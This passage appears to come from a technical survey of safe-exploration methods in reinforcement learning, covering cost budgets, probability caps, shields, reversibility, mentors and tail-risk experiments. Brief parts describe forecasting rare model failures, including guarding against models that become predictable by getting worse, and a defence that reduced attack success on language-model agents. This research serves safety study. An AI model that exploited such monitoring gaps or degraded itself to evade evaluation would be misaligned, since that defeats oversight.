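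Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the method can fail even under that assumption. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts. For all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

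They argue that no forecasting method can fix this if the common cases carry little information about the rare ones, so they change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the model for errors in the forecast from the test set to the deployment set. To discourage the model from becoming predictable by getting worse, they let each score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

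In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, forecast training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. The advantage was less clear for a reinforcement learning agent that had to avoid rare traps on a grid. Forecast training reduced the agent's error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher return did about as well.

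## Safe-exploration methods compared with risk-weighted objectives

An agent that learns by trial and error in the real world may have to experience a catastrophe before it has any data about one. Safe-exploration methods are meant to prevent this. Most of them restrict what the agent may do, especially while it is still learning, rather than change how it values outcomes.

A risk-weighted agent will always accept a catastrophic risk if avoiding it means a large enough loss elsewhere. In the test case, a CVaR agent with α = 0.05 refuses to run policy B when L is 60,000 and policy A loses 1. If policy A loses 2, the critical loss doubles to 100,000 and the agent runs policy B. A restriction that rules out policy B applies however much policy A loses, but it gives the agent no reason to be more careful than the restriction requires.

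Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe two ways of stating the safe-exploration problem. One adds a safety constraint to the reward, while the other keeps reward as the only objective but makes some losses so large or so permanent that an agent can't do well without avoiding them. Both face what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell which is which, it can only guess, whatever its attitude to risk. Every safe-exploration method therefore needs some extra information.

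### Budgets for expected cost

In a constrained MDP, the agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and it maximizes its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a budget d. In the test case, suppose that policy A reduces the agent's reward and that the catastrophic loss L counts as a cost. Policy B then has an expected cost of pL, so the agent may use it if pL is at most d. With d = 1, the agent may use policy B as long as L is at most 1,000,000.

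This matches the risk-neutral critical loss only because policy A's loss is also 1. If policy A loses 100, a risk-neutral agent runs policy B until L reaches 100 million, while the constrained agent still switches to policy A at 1 million. If policy A loses 0.01, the risk-neutral agent switches to it once L exceeds 10,000. The constrained agent keeps running policy B up to 1 million, using its whole budget to save 0.01, because the catastrophe isn't part of its reward.

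The usual way to enforce the budget is a Lagrange multiplier η, which acts as a price on cost. McCarthy and colleagues give the standard form:

min over η ≥ 0 of max over policies of { E[return] − η × (E[cost] − d) }

In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy with η held fixed and adjusting η. It raises η when the cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under budget.

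Suppose L is 2,000,000, so that policy B has an expected cost of 2, twice the budget. The agent's best option is to run policy B with probability 0.5. If policy A costs 1, η settles at 0.5, where the two policies are equally good. If policy A costs 100, η settles at 50, and the agent treats the catastrophe as though its weight ratio were 50. With a budget, the designer chooses the level of risk and the algorithm finds the weight, whereas a risk-weighted objective requires the designer to choose the weight and accept the resulting level of risk.

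The multiplier doesn't make learning safe, because η rises only after the agent's estimated cost exceeds the budget. If the agent has never seen the catastrophe, it estimates the cost of policy B as zero, η falls to zero, and the agent runs policy B.

### Caps on the probability of catastrophe

A designer can instead cap the probability of the catastrophe, regardless of its size. With a cap of 0.00001, the agent may run policy B however large L is. With a cap of 0.0000001, it may not, however small L is, even if L is less than the price of policy A. (If the cap applies to the agent's overall risk before it makes a random choice, the agent may still run policy B one time in ten.)

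The table gives the largest L for which the agent may always run policy B. In the third column, the constraint limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its expected value.

| Probability p | Expected cost at most 1 | CVaR of cost at most 1, α = 0.05 | Probability at most 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | none |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | any |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | any |

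Capping the probability of any loss at α is equivalent to requiring that VaR at level α be zero, so the cap, like VaR, does not account for the size of a loss. This matters less when all the catastrophes are about equally bad, as when each one destroys a robot.

The designer also has to decide what period the cap covers, as with a threshold for ignoring small probabilities. A cap of 0.00001 on the whole 1,000-step trajectory rules out policy B, while the same cap on each step allows it.

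### Shields that block actions

A shield removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses among the rest. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The designer labels some states as unsafe.
2. For every state and action, a program assumes that the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. It calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.
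3. The shield blocks the action if that probability is above a cap q.

They prove a guarantee for agents that perceive their state correctly. If the agent starts in a safe state and the shield always leaves it at least one action, its chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

1 − (1 − q)^T

This holds however badly the agent chooses among the allowed actions. With q = 0.00001, the limit is about 0.01 over 1,000 steps, but over a million steps it is 0.99995, which guarantees almost nothing. Looking further ahead in step 2 may make a particular system safer, but it doesn't improve the general limit.

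In a single decision, the shield treats policy B exactly as a probability cap does, but the earlier example of two brake failures shows how they differ over time. The main brake fails with probability 0.001, and the backup then fails with the same probability unless the vehicle takes a loss of 1 to protect it. With q = 0.00001, the shield lets the vehicle set off, because it could still protect the backup after a first failure. Once the main brake has failed, driving on without protection has a risk of 0.001, so the shield forces the vehicle to protect the backup. A cap of 0.00001 on the whole trajectory would allow a policy of never protecting the backup, because the chance of both failures is one in a million.

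If the vehicle couldn't buy protection, the shield would still let it set off, at a risk of one in a million. After a first failure, every action would carry a one-in-a-thousand risk and the shield would block them all. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state. They suggest a system might then abort or hand over to a human, but this helps only if doing so is safe. Older shields avoided stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available, but even the safest may be very dangerous.

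Scarbro and colleagues mainly study agents that can misperceive their state, such as a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Their method replaces the system's single estimate of its position with a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a specified probability. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable at every position in the set. In their case study, this shield could reduce the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that assumed perfect perception.

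### Staying where return is possible

Standard learning algorithms for MDPs usually assume either that someone resets the agent after each attempt or that it can get from any state to any other. Liaw and Plaut list Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) among those who pointed this out. Moldovan and Abbeel's work is part of an approach to safe exploration that tries to make the second assumption true by keeping the agent in states it can return from. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action only if it could return from every state that might follow.

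In the test case, this rule allows policy B if the agent can recover after losing L, no matter how large L and p are. If the loss destroys the agent, the strict rule forbids policy B no matter how small p is. A softer rule requires only that the agent be able to return with high probability, so it caps the probability of permanent losses only.

Reversibility is an imperfect substitute for safety. A trader can lose a fortune and still go back to work the next day, and many permanent actions, such as cutting a piece of wood to length, are harmless. The agent also has to know which changes it can undo before it makes them. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns this from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the data, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. The method doesn't formally guarantee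 the agent's performance, and the agent may have to observe some irreversible changes to learn the pattern.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues let the agent consult a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over from an autonomous vehicle. When asked, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. The agent never observes the chance of catastrophe, because in reality one only learns whether a catastrophe happened. It tries to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

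The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* takes these steps each time it acts:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained to imitate the mentor, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the states where it previously asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor took the proposed action, it finds the one most similar to the current state.
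3. If even that state is too different, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the example.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor occasionally at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

This works because of an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action in one state is used in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant times the distance between the states. A mistake in a familiar state can then add only a little risk.

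As the number of steps T grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero, but they can fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the paper's upper bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and its upper bound on the extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from other factors. If those factors are all 1, the agent could ask for help on up to about 3% of a million steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Bringing the bound on extra risk down to one in a million would take 10²⁴ steps even for n = 1. The agent may do much better than these bounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

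The result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this condition, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

In the test case, the agent does what the mentor would do. It doesn't need to know p or L, so it can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. But if the mentor runs policy B, the agent learns to run it too. Familiarity with a state doesn't protect the agent here, because even an entirely familiar state can carry a one-in-a-million risk.

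### When nobody is available to ask

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent without a mentor. It can abstain, which always earns zero, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less similar to it. The algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situation. The agent acts inside this region unless the evidence so far shows that acting is harmful, and abstains everywhere else.

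Caution of this kind is sometimes necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss. But caution can't always succeed. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all at distance 1,000 from the familiar one, and acting earns either 1 in all of them or 1 minus the distance, which is −999. The agent can find out which only by acting. If it never acts, it forfeits 1,000 in the first case, and if it acts even once, it loses at least 999 in the second.

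This method also deals with unfamiliar situations rather than rare accidents in familiar ones. If policy B is worthwhile on average in a familiar situation, running it is optimal by the paper's standard, as it would be for a risk-neutral agent.

### What someone has to know in advance

The methods differ in the information that someone has to supply before learning starts:

| Method | Information needed |
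|---|---|
| Cost budget with a Lagrange multiplier | A cost signal that includes the catastrophe |
| Cost budget that holds throughout learning | A cost signal and a policy known to stay safely within budget |
| Probability cap | Which outcomes are catastrophic and how likely each policy makes them |
| Shield | Which states are unsafe and the transition probabilities |
| Staying where return is possible | Which changes the agent can undo |
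| Asking for help | A mentor who avoids the catastrophe and a way to recognize similar states |
| Abstaining | A harmless default action and a limit on how fast rewards change |

Budgets, caps and shields require someone to identify the catastrophe in advance. An agent that asks for help doesn't need this information, although its mentor has to avoid the catastrophe, whether through knowledge or habit. A reversibility rule can also block a permanent loss that nobody has labelled as bad, but only if the agent's model includes that loss.

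The second row covers algorithms that guarantee the agent stays within budget while it learns, even though it doesn't know the costs at first. Plaut and colleagues note that two leading examples assume that the agent observes its costs and that someone resets it periodically. According to Liaw and Plaut, such methods generally also need a limit on how far any single step can violate the constraint.

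That limit affects how often the agent can explore. Suppose the budget is 1 and the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.9. If exploring costs at most 10, the agent can explore about 1% of the time and stay within budget on average. If exploring could cost 1,000,000, it can explore only one time in 10 million. The agent then has almost no opportunity to learn, unless it can rule out such a catastrophe on other grounds.

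### Experiments with tail-weighted costs

McCarthy and colleagues tested agents that limit the CVaR of their cost. In their first task, a maze, a short path usually costs 2 but costs 20 if a guard is present, while a longer path always costs 4. The limit is 5. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so an agent that limits expected cost may take it. The short path's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so an agent that limits CVaR should take the long path.

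The agent with the expected-cost limit took the short path in all ten training runs. An existing CVaR method found the long path in six. In the others it took neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring. When the guard appeared 10% of the time, the CVaR method found the long path in three of ten runs.

Their remedy, optimistic exploration, trains several networks to estimate the same quantities and measures how much they disagree. It steers the agent's exploratory actions towards places where the reward might be higher, and the cost lower, than the average estimate. With this change, the agent found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the less frequent one.

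They then tried two navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, where a robot has to reach a goal or press a button without hitting obstacles, and a third task of keeping a simulated building's temperature steady through power cuts. The tail cost in the table is the average over the worst half of episodes for the robot and the worst 5% for the building.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Reward | Mean cost | Tail cost |
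|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal, 10 | Expected-cost limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| | CVaR limit | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | CVaR limit, optimistic exploration | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Press button, 10 | Expected-cost limit | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | CVaR limit | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | CVaR limit, optimistic exploration | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Building, 720 | Expected-cost limit | −606 | 773 | 861 |
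| | CVaR limit | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | CVaR limit, optimistic exploration | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

Limiting CVaR greatly reduced the tail cost. It lowered reward only a little for the robot but a lot for the building. The benefit of optimistic exploration is less clear than in the maze. On both robot tasks, the two CVaR methods' rewards differ by an amount within the reported spread across training runs. With a stricter limit on the worst quarter of episodes, both methods exceeded the limit of 10 on the button task, with tail costs of 11.4 and 12.7.

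The agents with an expected-cost limit exceeded it on average in all three tasks, so including a constraint in the objective doesn't guarantee that the trained policy satisfies it. These experiments also don't show that learning was safe. McCarthy and colleagues say that their method aims for a safe policy at deployment and doesn't guarantee safety during exploration. The method treats uncertain costs optimistically, which may even lead the agent into danger.

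The bad outcomes in these tasks are also common. In the maze, the CVaR limit would allow the short path if the guard appeared less than about one time in 120. If the guard appeared one time in a million, the limit would rule out the short path only if the penalty for meeting the guard were more than about 150,000.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR as a penalty instead of a limit. Its training loss adds a penalty for the tail of the agent's safety costs to the error in the agent's predictions, so the agent can trade one against the other. In another Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, the robot reached 448 goals over 100 test episodes, against 239 for a version without a safety penalty and 329 for one that penalized the average safety cost. But the average violation cost was 0.05 both for this robot and for the version without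 a penalty, and 0.06 with the average-cost penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the robot reached more goals, but not that it became safer.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to language-model agents, giving an agent one safety budget for its whole workflow. Before each step, the system samples several outputs, estimates their risk with extra weight on the worst ones, and rejects the step if that risk exceeds the remaining budget. Averaged over four models, this reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 77% to 45%. With GPT-5.2, replacing the tail-weighted estimate with an average raised the rate from 48% to 78%. However, these attacks are frequent, and a handful of samples would almost never include a one-in-a-million output.

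### Do existing methods fail on rare catastrophes?

Lee and colleagues argue that the three main families of safe reinforcement learning all handle black swans badly. Worst-case methods are too conservative, risk-sensitive methods miss rare events, and constrained methods depend on a threshold that is hard to choose.

The first criticism is correct for minimax, which gives up 1 to avoid any larger loss, however unlikely. Lee and colleagues compare this to never depositing money in case the bank fails. They extend the criticism to methods that plan for the worst model in a limited set, arguing that the set has to grow to include black swans. But it doesn't have to grow without limit, and how conservative the method becomes depends on how large a set the designer chooses. If the worst model in the set gives the catastrophe a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the critical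 loss is 10,000, compared with 1 for minimax.

Lee and colleagues criticize risk-sensitive methods on the grounds that rare events barely affect the variance of the return. This is a problem with the variance approximation, not with entropic risk itself (see the section on exponential utility). They don't discuss CVaR in this part of their argument, though CVaR does respond to rare losses.

The severity of the threshold problem depends on the type of constraint. If the designer underestimates the probability of catastrophe, p, by a factor of ten, an expected-cost budget allows losses ten times too large. With a probability cap, the same mistake can change the decision from forbidding every loss to allowing every loss. The designer can rarely tell from the data whether p is one in 100,000 or one in a million, and so may have little basis for choosing between caps on either side of it.

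Lee and colleagues also say that black swans require a lower threshold, which makes policies more conservative. Lowering a limit on cost or variance does have this effect, but one of their examples is a minimum expected return, and lowering a minimum weakens the constraint. They recommend defining constraints in terms of states and actions instead of total returns. Constrained MDPs already allow this through the cost signal, and shields work directly on states and actions.

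They also object that extreme outliers slow the convergence of distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns. If each update multiplies the error by γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 times larger needs only about 690 more updates to reach the same absolute accuracy. Observing the outlier at all is usually harder.

The strongest objection comes from their own definition of an S-black swan, a catastrophe that the agent perceives as impossible. The agent expects no loss from such a catastrophe, so a policy that risks it can satisfy any limit on expected loss or on the probability of catastrophe, and a shield built from the agent's model won't block it. Changing the threshold doesn't help, but a mentor can steer the agent away from a danger missing from its model, provided that the mentor recognizes the danger.
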